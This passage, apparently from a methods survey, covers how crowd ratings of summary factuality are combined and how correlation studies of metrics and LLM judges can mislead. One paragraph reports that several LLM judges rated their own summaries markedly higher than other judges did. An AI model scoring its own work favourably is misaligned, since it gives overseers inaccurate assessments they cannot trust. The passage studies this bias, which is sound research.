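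Ratings are usually averaged. The mean keeps information that a vote discards, such as whether a summary passed narrowly or easily. But it assumes that the step from 1 to 2 means as much as the step from 4 to 5, and that workers use the scale in the same way. Tang and colleagues found that workers use it differently. Some pooled benchmarks later use a threshold to turn the ratings into yes-or-no labels.

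### Letting evidence outweigh votes

Counting votes works badly when annotators have to search for evidence, because two people may miss a passage that a third has found. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, built a benchmark of 1,913 claims from chatbots' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators checked each claim against a fixed set of web pages, so the labels reflect whether a claim is true rather than whether it is consistent with one source document. The annotators chose mainly between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", and recorded the passage they relied on.

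A single vote for "supported" or "refuted" overrides two votes for "not enough information", because it comes with evidence. If some annotators say "supported" and others "refuted", the majority decides. A claim is labelled unintelligible or impossible to check only if all three annotators chose that label. These rules settled 98% of the factuality labels, and two more annotators discussed the rest.

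The approach makes sense if people overlook evidence more often than they misread it. Otherwise it increases errors. If each annotator mistook a loosely related passage for support on 5% of the claims that the pages neither support nor contradict, at least one of the three would make this mistake on 14% of those claims, usually overriding two correct votes. Niwa and colleagues had two other people relabel 50 claims, and both matched the benchmark's label on 94%. However, those two received the passage that the first annotators had used, so the check tested how well people had read the passages more than how well they had searched for evidence.

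### Estimating how reliable each worker is

More accurate workers' votes should count for more, but researchers seldom have the right answers to measure accuracy against. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses this problem in medical records, where several doctors had taken the same patient's history and nobody knew the true facts. Its method estimates the true labels and the error rates together.

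Let $\pi_k$ be the share of texts whose true label is $k$, and let $\theta_{jkl}$ be the probability that worker $j$ answers $l$ when the true label is $k$. Let $p_{ik}$ be the current estimate of the probability that text $i$ has true label $k$, and let $y_{ij}$ be worker $j$'s answer for text $i$. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm runs as follows.

1. Start with a guess at each $p_{ik}$, such as the share of workers who chose $k$.
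2. Treat those probabilities as fractional counts and use them to estimate how common each label is and how often each worker confuses one label with another:

$$\pi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_{ik}, \qquad \theta_{jkl} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_{ij}=l} p_{ik}}{\sum_{i \text{ labelled by } j} p_{ik}}$$

3. Use these estimates to update the probabilities for every text by Bayes' rule:

$$p_{ik} \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{jk\,y_{ij}}$$

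4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Workers who tend to side with the emerging consensus gain weight, which shifts the consensus, which in turn changes the weights.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which the model overrules the majority. Their numbers carry over easily to summaries. Suppose 20% of summaries are inconsistent. Worker 1 flags 75% of the inconsistent summaries but also 40% of the consistent ones. For worker 2 the figures are 65% and 30%, and for worker 3 they are 90% and 20%. Workers 1 and 2 flag a summary, and worker 3 does not:

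$$\text{inconsistent: } 0.2 \times 0.75 \times 0.65 \times 0.10 = 0.00975$$

$$\text{consistent: } 0.8 \times 0.40 \times 0.30 \times 0.80 = 0.0768$$

Although two of three workers flagged the summary, the probability that it is inconsistent is only 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%. This is partly because inconsistent summaries are rare in this example. If half of all summaries were inconsistent, the probability would be 34%.

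When inconsistent summaries are rare, the more probable label can differ from the majority vote, even if all workers are equally good. In the earlier example with three such workers and 10% of summaries inconsistent, a summary flagged by two workers has only a 31% probability of being inconsistent. If the researcher always keeps the more probable label, a summary is labelled inconsistent only when all three workers flag it, which is the last row of the table above. This rule makes the fewest mistakes overall (56 in 1,000, against 104 for majority vote), but it misses about half of the factual errors. A researcher who cares about those errors should therefore keep the probabilities or lower the threshold for labelling a summary inconsistent.

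The model handles some kinds of bad work well. A worker who calls 90% of summaries consistent without reading them has no effect, because their vote multiplies both products by the same factor, which cancels out. A worker who reversed every answer would be as informative as one who was always right, as long as most of the others answered properly. If too many reversed their answers, the model could not recover the truth. Swapping the two labels fits the votes equally well, so the model needs information from outside the votes to determine which is which. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) used about five texts with known labels per class for this.

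Small workloads are a more common problem. In one of the datasets that Paun and colleagues analysed, the typical worker labelled 20 items. If 10% of summaries contain an error, someone who labels 20 of them sees about two errors, far too few to estimate how often they catch one. Hierarchical versions of the model reduce the problem by pulling each worker's estimates towards the average of all workers.

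### How MACE differs

MACE, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, is a simpler model that Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, designed to catch people who click without reading. On each text, worker $j$ either gives the right answer, with probability $\theta_j$, or "spams". A spamming worker picks answer $l$ with probability $\xi_{jl}$, whatever the text contains. The probability of answering $l$ when the truth is $k$ is therefore

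$$P(l \mid k) = \theta_j\,\mathbb{1}[l = k] + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_{jl}$$

MACE assumes that annotators who read carefully always choose the right label. Hovy and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic, but having fewer parameters makes the model less likely to fit coincidences in the data. With $K$ labels, Dawid and Skene's model needs $K(K-1)$ parameters per worker and MACE needs $K$. For FRANK's seven kinds of error plus "no error", Dawid and Skene's model needs 56 per worker and MACE needs 8.

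For yes-or-no labels, both models use two numbers to describe each worker, and MACE can describe any worker who flags inconsistent summaries at least as often as consistent ones. The practical difference is that Dawid and Skene's model estimates how common each label is from the votes, whereas MACE assumes the labels are equally likely. Suppose about 10% of summaries contain errors, and two of the same three 80%-accurate workers flag a summary. If both models estimated the workers' accuracy correctly, MACE would put the probability of an error at 80%, and Dawid and Skene's model would put it at 31%. In practice, MACE would probably account for some of the imbalance through its estimates of how workers spam, but the two models may still give different labels when errors are rare.

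How much an annotation model improves on majority vote depends on how bad the worst workers are. The test closest to factual consistency uses 800 textual entailment items, for each of which ten MTurk workers judged whether one sentence follows from another. Paun and colleagues report an accuracy of 90% for majority vote, 92% for Dawid and Skene's model and 93% for MACE. A model that estimated each item's difficulty but treated all workers alike reached 89%. On labels from an online word game, where many players were careless, majority vote reached 88%, MACE 93% and Dawid and Skene's model 94%. The models brought no clear gain on two other datasets, where most workers were excellent. Researchers who have already screened their workers, as FRANK's did, can therefore expect a smaller gain.

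MACE's trust scores also help decide which workers to rehire. On the entailment items, they correlated at 0.91 with workers' true accuracy, compared with 0.70 for a worker's average kappa with the others. Dropping the quarter of items on which MACE was least confident raised its accuracy from 93% to 98%. Dropping them is useful for a training set, but in a test set it removes the hard cases on which metrics are most likely to differ.

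### How many workers are enough

Falke and colleagues tested how crowd labels improve as more workers are added. Two people from their laboratory labelled 140 sentences from 50 machine-written news summaries and merged their labels into a reference standard. Fourteen crowd workers judged each sentence, and the researchers merged the answers of different subsets of workers with MACE. Cohen's kappa between the crowd and the standard was about 0.65 with three workers and 0.74 with nine. Adding the remaining five did not improve it further.

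If workers were equally good and erred independently, and a majority vote of three reached a kappa of 0.65, a majority vote of nine should reach roughly 0.9, depending slightly on how rare the errors are. Kappa instead levelled off at 0.74, which suggests that workers tended to go wrong on the same sentences, although the samples are small and the laboratory's own labels may contain mistakes.

In *Best Practices for Crowd-based Evaluation of German Summarization*, Iskender, Polzehl and Möller (2020) compared the rules for combining ratings. They collected 24 ratings of each of 50 summaries of posts from a telecom company's customer forum, on nine aspects of quality. These did not include factual error, though informativeness and usefulness are fairly close to it. All workers had passed a language test and a test of judging summaries. The table gives Spearman correlations with the mean rating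 of two linguistics students, who served as experts. CrowdTruth is a method that weights workers and was designed to make use of disagreement.

| Aspect | Mean | Majority vote | CrowdTruth | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Structure and coherence | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Usefulness | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Informativeness | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

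The mean did best on seven of the nine aspects and CrowdTruth on the other two, but none of the differences was statistically significant. One would still expect this pattern, because MACE and majority vote treat the five points of the scale as unrelated categories, so a 4 and a 5 disagree as much as a 1 and a 5. A model that helps with yes-or-no labels can therefore do worse than a plain average on ratings.

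Iskender and colleagues also found that adding another worker stopped being worth the money at between five and eight workers, depending on the aspect, and they judged three too few. That is fairly consistent with Falke's use of nine, but many factuality datasets, including FRANK, have only three.

### When more workers do not help

Adding workers only reduces errors that vary from person to person. Suppose workers are right 80% of the time on average, but all of them get the same 10% of summaries wrong. They must then be right 88.9% of the time on the other 90%. A majority vote of three workers would be right on 87% of all summaries and a vote of five on 89%, but no number of workers would get past 90%.

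Workers can make the same mistake as one another. FRANK's workers overlooked pronouns with nothing to refer to, and Passonneau and Carpenter describe a project on labelling names in text where annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names. Models of worker reliability do not solve this, because they assume that workers err independently once the true label is fixed. If nine workers misread an item in the same way, the model treats their labels as nine separate pieces of evidence and assigns a very high probability to the wrong label. It may also lower its estimate of the reliability of the one worker who labelled the item correctly.

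Adding item difficulty sounds like a remedy. In the GLAD model, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets it out, the probability that worker $m$ labels item $i$ correctly is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_m\beta_i}}$$

where $\alpha_m$ is the worker's ability and $\beta_i$ is how easy the item is. This helps with items that split good workers. But an item that fools everyone produces no split, so it looks easy.

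Shared mistakes also distort the comparison of metrics. If a metric accepts the same fluent but unsupported sentences as the workers, those errors count as agreement with the labels, and the metric may rank above a better one.

### The highest correlation a perfect metric could show

Noise limits correlations too. Suppose a worker's rating $z$ of a summary is its true value $t$ plus random noise $e$ that has nothing to do with $t$. The reliability of a single rating is

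$$\rho_1 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(t)}{\mathrm{Var}(t)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

which is also the correlation to expect between two workers. Averaging $n$ ratings divides the variance of the noise by $n$, and the reliability of the mean follows from the Spearman–Brown formula:

$$\rho_n = \frac{n\rho_1}{1+(n-1)\rho_1}$$

A perfect metric would output $t$ itself. Its covariance with the mean rating $\bar{z}$ is simply $\mathrm{Var}(t)$, because the noise cancels out on average, but the noise still inflates the variance of the ratings:

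$$\mathrm{Corr}(t,\bar{z}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(t)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(t)\left(\mathrm{Var}(t)+\mathrm{Var}(e)/n\right)}} = \sqrt{\rho_n}$$

The noise ceiling is the correlation a perfect model would reach with noisy human ratings. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) calculates it for crowd ratings of how safe streets look. A single rating had a reliability of about 0.14, so even a perfect model could reach a correlation of only 0.37 with one rating per image. The ceiling rose to 0.78 with ten ratings per image and 0.87 with twenty.

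The factual consistency ratings that Tang and colleagues collected have similar problems. Krippendorff's alpha, which is roughly the reliability of a single rating, was 0.22 for XSum and 0.04 for CNN/DailyMail on the five-point scale. With three ratings per summary, even a perfect metric's correlation with the average rating across individual summaries would be about 0.68 on XSum and 0.33 on CNN/DailyMail. To raise this correlation to 0.9, researchers would need 16 ratings per XSum summary and over 100 per CNN/DailyMail summary.

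The formula assumes that all items are equally noisy. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates the ceiling without that assumption and tests this method on speech quality ratings.

Many researchers treat the agreement between two people as the ceiling for a metric's agreement with human ratings. This ceiling is too low, as *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) shows for essay marking, because a second worker's ratings contain noise that a perfect metric's would not. If two workers' ratings have a correlation of 0.49, a perfect metric would reach 0.70 with either of them. A metric that agrees with a worker better than a second worker does may therefore still be far from perfect.

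The same reasoning gives Spearman's correction for attenuation, which estimates what the correlation would be without noise:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_n}}$$

Here $\rho_x$ is the metric's reliability, which is 1 for a program that always gives the same text the same score and lower for an LLM judge whose verdict changes from run to run. For the streets, the correction raised the correlation from 0.26 to 0.36.

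Corrected values can be far off when the reliabilities are low or estimated from little data. In a simulation with a true correlation of 0.80, *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* reports corrected values from 0.38 to 1.72, though no correlation can exceed 1. *Measured or Real?* (2026) recommends correcting only when both reliabilities pass a significance test, and then dividing by the upper ends of their confidence intervals so that the correction errs on the small side. The formula also fails when the metric and the workers share errors. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* explains that noise can then raise a correlation instead of lowering it. The correction also can't help choose between two deterministic metrics, because it divides both correlations by the same number.

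Ratings with a high ceiling can still measure the wrong thing. SummEval's five crowd workers had an alpha of 0.49, which implies a ceiling of about 0.91, yet their average ratings had almost no correlation with the experts'. A metric could come close to that ceiling by tracking the overall impression the workers shared. *HaRiM+* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2022), like several earlier papers, left out SummEval's crowd ratings and tested its metric against the expert ratings alone.

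### Keeping disagreement as data

All of these rules treat disagreement between annotators as error, but some researchers object that it can be informative. Paun and colleagues point out that experts disagree too. Some texts support more than one reading, and audits of existing benchmarks have found ambiguous items. If two workers call an ambiguous summary inconsistent and a third does not, a single label hides the doubt, and a metric that gives the summary a middling score loses credit for what may be the best answer. The alternative is to publish every vote and compare the metric's score with the share of workers who found an error.

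Carelessness also produces splits. Three independent workers who are each right 80% of the time will split on 48% of summaries even if none is ambiguous. At 90% accuracy they will split on 27%, which is about how often one of FRANK's workers dissented. Workers also contradicted their own earlier ratings when Tang and colleagues had them repeat the task, which is hard to explain by settled differences of opinion.

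Much disagreement also disappears when annotators discuss their ratings. In *Reliability of human evaluation for text summarization* (Iskender, Polzehl and Möller, 2021), two experts rated 50 summaries separately and then met to discuss their differences. Kappa rose from 0.23 to 0.64 for overall quality and from −0.04 to 0.57 for informativeness. This suggests that many of the first ratings reflected slips or different interpretations of the question. It doesn't prove this, because such meetings tend to bring ratings together anyway, as Iskender and colleagues acknowledge.

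A single label is easier to justify for factual errors than for matters of taste, because the source document usually determines the answer once people agree on what counts as support. Publishing the separate votes as well takes almost no effort and lets others combine them differently. When annotators disagree, three votes alone don't show whether the summary is ambiguous or someone read it carelessly. Finding out requires a second review, ideally one in which each annotator has to identify the passage they based their answer on.

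## Correlation studies and what distorts them

A correlation with human ratings shows that a metric's scores rise and fall with the ratings, but not why. If some of the systems that produced the texts make more factual errors than the others and also write in a recognisable style, a metric that responds only to that style will still correlate with the ratings.

### FRANK's demonstration

Pagnoni and colleagues plotted metric scores against human judgements for the summaries in FRANK. They fitted one line through all the points, then a separate line for each combination of system and dataset. For FEQA, a question-answering metric, the overall line rose but the separate lines were almost flat. FEQA gave higher average scores to groups with fewer errors, but within a group its scores were almost unrelated to which summaries had errors. For FactCC, an entailment metric trained on sentences with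 artificial errors, the overall line was also steeper than the separate ones.

This matters a great deal in FRANK because its groups differ so much. The workers found errors in 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of the XSum ones. Without reading any articles, a program that only recognised which dataset a summary came from, perhaps by counting its sentences, would have a correlation of about 0.51 with the yes-or-no labels. If it instead looked up each system's average error rate on that dataset, it would reach 0.61.

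### Partial correlation

Partial correlation removes the part of each score that the group predicts. Let $g(s)$ be the system and dataset that summary $s$ came from. Regressing the metric's scores on this category means choosing one number $w_g$ per group to minimise

$$\sum_s \left(x_s - w_{g(s)}\right)^2$$

Setting the derivative for each $w_g$ to zero gives the group's average score, so the residual is simply the distance from that average. The same regression on the human scores gives a second set of residuals, and the partial correlation is the Pearson correlation between the two sets:

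$$\Delta x_s = x_s - \bar{x}_{g(s)}, \qquad \Delta z_s = z_s - \bar{z}_{g(s)}, \qquad r_{\text{partial}} = \frac{\sum_s \Delta x_s\,\Delta z_s}{\sqrt{\sum_s \Delta x_s^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_s \Delta z_s^2}}$$

Here is an invented case with two systems, two metrics X and Y, and human scores Z.

| Summary | X | Y | Z | X residual | Y residual | Z residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A, 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
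| System A, 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| System A, 3 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| System B, 1 | 6 | 6 | 9 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| System B, 2 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| System B, 3 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Across all six summaries, the correlation with the human scores is 0.84 for X and 0.43 for Y. Controlling for system, the partial correlations are 0 for X and 1 for Y. X only separates the two systems, while Y identifies the worst summary from each system but does not show that system B is better.

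The pooled correlation is a mixture of the two abilities. If $\eta_X^2$ and $\eta_Z^2$ are the shares of variance that lie between groups, and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between group averages, then

$$r_{\text{pooled}} = \eta_X\eta_Z\, r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-\eta_X^2)(1-\eta_Z^2)}\; r_{\text{partial}}$$

For X the shares are 0.86 and 0.82, which gives 0.84 × 1 plus nothing.

Controlling for the system leaves differences between documents in place. Some articles may be harder to summarise, and a metric may give low scores to every summary of a long article. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, distinguish four ways of grouping scores, and these differ in what they hold constant:

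| Correlation | Differences between systems | Differences between documents |
|---|---|---|
| All texts pooled | Kept | Kept |
| Within each document, then averaged | Kept | Removed |
| Within each system, then averaged | Removed | Kept |
| Between system averages | The only thing measured | Averaged out |

Partial correlation by system is similar to the third row. None of the four tests removes both kinds of difference, so none is suitable for a developer who wants to pick the best of several summaries that one system wrote of one article.

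### What FRANK found in 2021

Every metric that Pagnoni and colleagues tested had a low correlation with the human scores when they controlled for system and dataset. Each cell below gives the Pearson correlation, then the Spearman correlation. DAE is an entailment metric that checks the grammatical relations in a summary one by one, and QAGS is a question-answering metric. OpenIE is a simple baseline that extracts and matches subject–relation–object triples. BERTScore precision here compares the summary with the article.

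| Metric | All data | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore precision | 0.27 / 0.24 | 0.35 / 0.29 | 0.18 / 0.09 |
| FactCC | 0.20 / 0.30 | 0.36 / 0.33 | 0.07 / 0.25 |
| DAE | 0.16 / 0.14 | 0.25 / 0.24 | 0.04 / 0.28 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.13 / 0.09 | 0.11 / 0.09 | 0.16 / 0.10 |
| OpenIE | 0.11 / 0.02 | 0.16 / 0.15 | 0.00 / −0.45 |
| QAGS | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.13 / 0.09 | −0.02 / 0.01 |
| FEQA | 0.00 / 0.01 | −0.01 / −0.01 | 0.02 / 0.07 |

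The metrics in these figures are now several years old. Even at the time, a general similarity measure did about as well as the best metric built for factual error, and ROUGE-L beat both question-answering metrics. After the researchers corrected a problem with their BERTScore results, BERTScore precision still had the highest overall Pearson correlation and FactCC the highest Spearman. DAE's input limit cut off part of the longer CNN/DailyMail articles, which put it at a disadvantage on that dataset. The researchers tested whether one metric beat another using Williams' test, a paired test for correlations that share the same human scores.

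FactCC's Pearson correlation fell from 0.36 on CNN/DailyMail to 0.07 on XSum, and DAE's from 0.25 to 0.04. Pagnoni and colleagues suggest that these metrics miss the errors typical of XSum, where summaries often add information that the article lacks. That is plausible, but the correlation would fall somewhat even for a metric that was equally good on both datasets. A metric that flags 70% of summaries with an error and 30% of those without one has a correlation with the labels of 0.40 when 43% of summaries contain an error, but 0.23 when 92% do, because so few summaries are then correct.

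By contrast, FactCC's Spearman correlation falls only to 0.25 and DAE's rises slightly, but these figures may be misleading. Most XSum summaries share the lowest possible human score, and subtracting group averages makes those equal scores unequal. About 16% of the best XSum system's summaries were free of errors, so a faulty summary from that system has a residual of −0.16, compared with −0.03 for one from the weakest systems. Ranking the residuals therefore orders faulty summaries by system, which reintroduces the differences between systems. This could also explain why OpenIE has a Spearman correlation of −0.45 on XSum but a Pearson correlation of exactly zero.

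### Leaving out one kind of error at a time

To see which errors each metric detected, Pagnoni and colleagues recalculated the partial correlations with one category of error left out of the human scores. If a metric's correlation drops without a category, the metric was detecting errors of that kind. They used three broad categories: errors within a statement (the wrong action, participant or circumstance), errors in how statements connect (unclear pronouns and false links), and content that a reader cannot check against the article.

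BERTScore's correlation came mainly from uncheckable content, and the metric responded little to errors within a statement. ROUGE-L showed a similar pattern, with a negative result for errors within a statement. FactCC did best on those errors but hardly responded to faulty connections, although its training data included swapped pronouns. DAE did best on faulty connections, where both question-answering metrics had negative results.

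Leaving out a rare error category can barely change the correlation, so a small drop does not prove that a metric misses that kind of error. False links, for example, made up only 3% of the errors. The results for connections also depend heavily on unclear pronouns, which FRANK's workers often overlooked.

### Copying and overall impressions

Differences in style can mislead even when all the summaries come from one dataset. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, compared FactCC and a later version of DAE with a measure called density, which is the average length of the passages a summary copies from its article. On SummEval's ratings from 16 systems, density correlated with human judgements of faithfulness about as well as DAE did, and better than FactCC. The two trained metrics followed copying more closely than they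 followed the human ratings:

| Metric | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with density |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| DAE | 0.38 | 0.76 |

Partial correlation can remove a numerical variable $D$ as well as a category:

$$r_{XZ\cdot D} = \frac{r_{XZ} - r_{XD}\,r_{ZD}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{XD}^2)(1-r_{ZD}^2)}}$$

If density's correlation with the ratings was also 0.38, then controlling for copying reduces DAE's correlation to about 0.15 and FactCC's to about 0.18.

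Durmus and colleagues also counted how often each metric ranked two systems in the same order as the human ratings did. Over all pairs, density matched the human order 81% of the time, DAE 80% and FactCC 79%. Among systems that copied little and still had high faithfulness ratings, all three fell to between 38% and 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Human ratings of such similar systems are noisy, but noise alone would only pull the figures towards 50%. A metric they trained to ignore density reached 59% on these pairs and 85% overall.

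Human raters can also introduce a confounder. If their overall impression of a summary influences every score they give it, as seems to have happened with SummEval's crowd workers, a metric that measures fluency will also correlate with their consistency ratings. Dai and colleagues describe a remedy that resembles partial correlation. It sorts the summaries into groups with similar ratings on one quality, calculates the correlation for another quality within each group, and averages the results.

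### Does controlling for the system remove too much?

Partial correlation removes some real differences in factuality between systems. On CNN/DailyMail, 75% of summaries from an early neural system contained an error, compared with 24% of BART's. A metric might score the early system lower because it detected those errors or because it penalised the system's style, and partial correlation removes the difference in scores either way.

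Statistical evidence also favours pooling. Gao and colleagues compared 12 correlation measures using 32 metrics and six collections of human ratings. Pooled Pearson correlation separated pairs of metrics most clearly, with an average p-value of 0.107, against 0.168 for Pearson correlation within each system. It also gave the most stable rankings. When they split the documents into random halves, the two rankings of metrics had a Kendall correlation of 0.77, against 0.65 for the within-system measure.

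However, stability is a weak defence because a confounder can also be stable. The program that recognises FRANK's datasets would have nearly the same correlation on any random half of the documents. Gao and colleagues themselves cite machine translation research showing that pooled and system-level measures can make comparisons between metrics unfair.

What to control for depends on how the metric will be used, as Dai and colleagues argue about correlation measures in general. Controlling for the system removes the differences that matter if the metric will be used to choose between summarisers, but it makes sense if the metric will be used to find faulty texts from a single summariser. Pooled correlation suits a service that screens text from many systems, provided that the mix of systems in the test resembles the mix the service will screen.

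When a correlation study keeps the differences between systems, a metric can do well by detecting which system wrote a response from its style. *Q²*, a 2021 paper on a question-answering metric for dialogue, avoids this by building artificial systems from existing responses, with 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the responses inconsistent, and testing whether metrics rank these systems correctly. However, the test has only five systems, and real systems do differ in style.

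One very good or very bad system can also inflate Pearson's coefficient in a system-level correlation. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) takes up this problem from earlier work on translation. Suppose a metric and human judges each give four systems a score of 60 or 62, and each of the four possible pairs of scores occurs once. The correlation is zero. Adding a fifth system that scores 55 on both raises it to 0.88, though the metric is no better at ordering the original four.

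Large gaps between systems have a similar effect. Dai and colleagues report that recent summarisers typically improved on their baselines by 0.5 ROUGE points. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) reports that ROUGE has almost no correlation with human judgement when systems are that close. ROUGE's respectable system-level correlations come from pairs of systems that are 5 or 10 points apart, and developers seldom need a metric to tell such systems apart.

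### LLM judges in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies report much higher correlations for LLM judges than FRANK did for older metrics, but these studies and FRANK measure different things. The review *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) criticises how researchers validate metrics, because they use different tasks, different correlation coefficients and human ratings of varying quality, and often get inconsistent results.

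Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 as judges. Each judge rated six summaries of every document, five by the same models and one by a person. Kendall correlation with crowd workers' ratings of faithfulness was between 0.66 and 0.74. The researchers calculated the correlation within each document and averaged the results, which keeps the difficulty of a document from inflating it but does not remove the effect of differences between systems. If the human summary were always the most faithful, a judge that put it first and ordered the other five at random would have an average correlation of 0.33.

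The judges also favoured their own summaries. Adding Claude's rating of its own summaries to those of the other four judges cut the human advantage over Claude in faithfulness from 0.49 points to 0.26. Since this was one rating among five, Claude must have rated its summaries about 1.15 points higher than the other judges did, on a five-point scale. The same calculation gives 0.3 points for Kimi and 1.0 for Qwen. Liu and colleagues left these ratings out of their main results, but they mention no such exclusion when describing the correlation check.

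*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports Pearson correlations of 0.55 to 0.75 between SummEval's consistency ratings and the scores of seven somewhat older judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers apparently did not control for which system wrote each summary. Most SummEval systems have nearly perfect consistency ratings, so a few poor ones may account for much of the correlation. Noise in the judges' scores probably explains little of why the correlations fall short of 1, since each judge's consistency scores barely changed when the researchers added typing errors, line breaks or synonyms to the prompt.

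The highest correlation comes from system averages. In *CourtPressGER* (2025), a dataset of German court decisions and press releases, an LLM judge's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.99 with human rankings of ten model configurations, once the direction of the ranking is reversed. Kendall's coefficient was 0.82, so the judge and the human raters ordered 4 of the 45 pairs of configurations differently. The ratings covered overall quality, not factual error alone.

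| Study | Result | What the researchers compared | Differences between systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Kendall 0.66–0.74 | Six summaries of each document | Kept |
| Choi and colleagues | Pearson 0.55–0.75 | SummEval summaries | Apparently kept |
| *CourtPressGER* | Pearson 0.99 | Ten system averages | The only thing measured |

A metric that ranks systems almost perfectly may still be unreliable on individual texts. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) cites a dialogue study in which metrics ranked the systems perfectly, but their agreement with people on individual items ranged from 0.12 to 0.61.

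Correlation is also unaffected by constant bias. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five factuality metrics, including GPT-4 Turbo as a judge, on datasets with at most six systems each. They considered this too few for reliable correlations, so they compared estimated error rates instead. On summaries of media interviews, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the systems' error rate by 12 percentage points, while the smaller MiniCheck-RoBERTa overestimated it by 11, though the two had the same balanced accuracy. The metrics also still favoured copied wording. On summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared most of their wording with the source.

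The choice of texts can raise a correlation even within one system. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tested newer judges, of which Claude Opus 5 agreed best with human labels of faithfulness. The researchers had balanced their sample by an initial judge's scores so that it contained enough texts of every quality. Balancing is sensible for tuning a prompt, but it widens the spread of scores. A judge with a correlation of 0.50 on an ordinary mix of texts would reach 0.65 if balancing by its scores increased their standard deviation by half.

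Another approach is to model the raters. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits a statistical model to SummEval ratings from 17 open-weight judges, separating each summary's quality from each judge's severity. This corrects for harsh and lenient judges, but not for differences between systems. Its main human comparison also combines SummEval's three experts with its five crowd workers, although the two groups' average ratings were almost uncorrelated.

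None of these studies reports a partial correlation like FRANK's, so the rise from 0.2 or 0.3 in 2021 to around 0.7 in 2026 reflects both better metrics and easier tests. The effect of easier tests can be large. About 38% of the variance in FRANK's yes-or-no labels lies between its groups. If the same share of the variance in a metric's scores lay between groups, and its group averages matched the human ones perfectly, a partial correlation of 0.30 would appear as a pooled correlation of 0.56.

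## How paired tests compare two metrics

On FRANK, FactCC had a correlation of 0.20 with the human scores and DAE had 0.16, after Pagnoni and colleagues controlled for system and dataset. ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, had 0.14 and BLEU had 0.10. Both gaps are 0.04 and come from the same 2,250 summaries, but chance could easily explain FactCC's lead over DAE and probably doesn't explain ROUGE-1's lead over BLEU. This is because ROUGE-1 and BLEU score summaries much more similarly than FactCC and DAE do, and only a paired test takes that similarity into account.

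### Why separate tests do not settle it

Statistics software usually prints a p-value next to a correlation. The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least that far from zero if the true correlation were zero. With 2,250 summaries, any correlation above about 0.04 has a p-value below 0.05. All four metrics meet this threshold, and so does QAGS with a correlation of 0.06.

A metric whose correlation with human judgements is statistically significant is not necessarily better than one whose correlation is not. Graham and Baldwin (2014), in *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment*, call that inference flawed because the two correlations may differ only by chance. For example, on FRANK's 1,000 XSum summaries, FactCC had a correlation of 0.07 (p = 0.02) and DAE had 0.04 (p = 0.16). If FactCC and DAE correlate with each other at 0.10 on XSum, as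 they do across FRANK, a paired test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.48.

Confidence intervals mislead in the other direction. The usual 95% intervals run from 0.10 to 0.18 for ROUGE-1 and from 0.06 to 0.14 for BLEU, so half of each overlaps with the other. Each interval allows for luck in which summaries were in the sample, but much of that luck affects both metrics equally and cancels out when one correlation is subtracted from the other. If each correlation has standard error $\sigma$, and $c$ is the correlation between the two estimates across repeated samples, then

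$$\text{SE of the difference} = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-c)}$$

If each metric's estimate has standard error $\sigma$, their 95% intervals stop overlapping when the gap between the estimates exceeds $3.92\sigma$. But the difference is significant at $2.77\sigma$ if the correlation $c$ between the estimates is 0, and at $0.88\sigma$ if $c = 0.9$. Non-overlapping intervals are therefore good evidence of a difference, but we can conclude very little from overlap.

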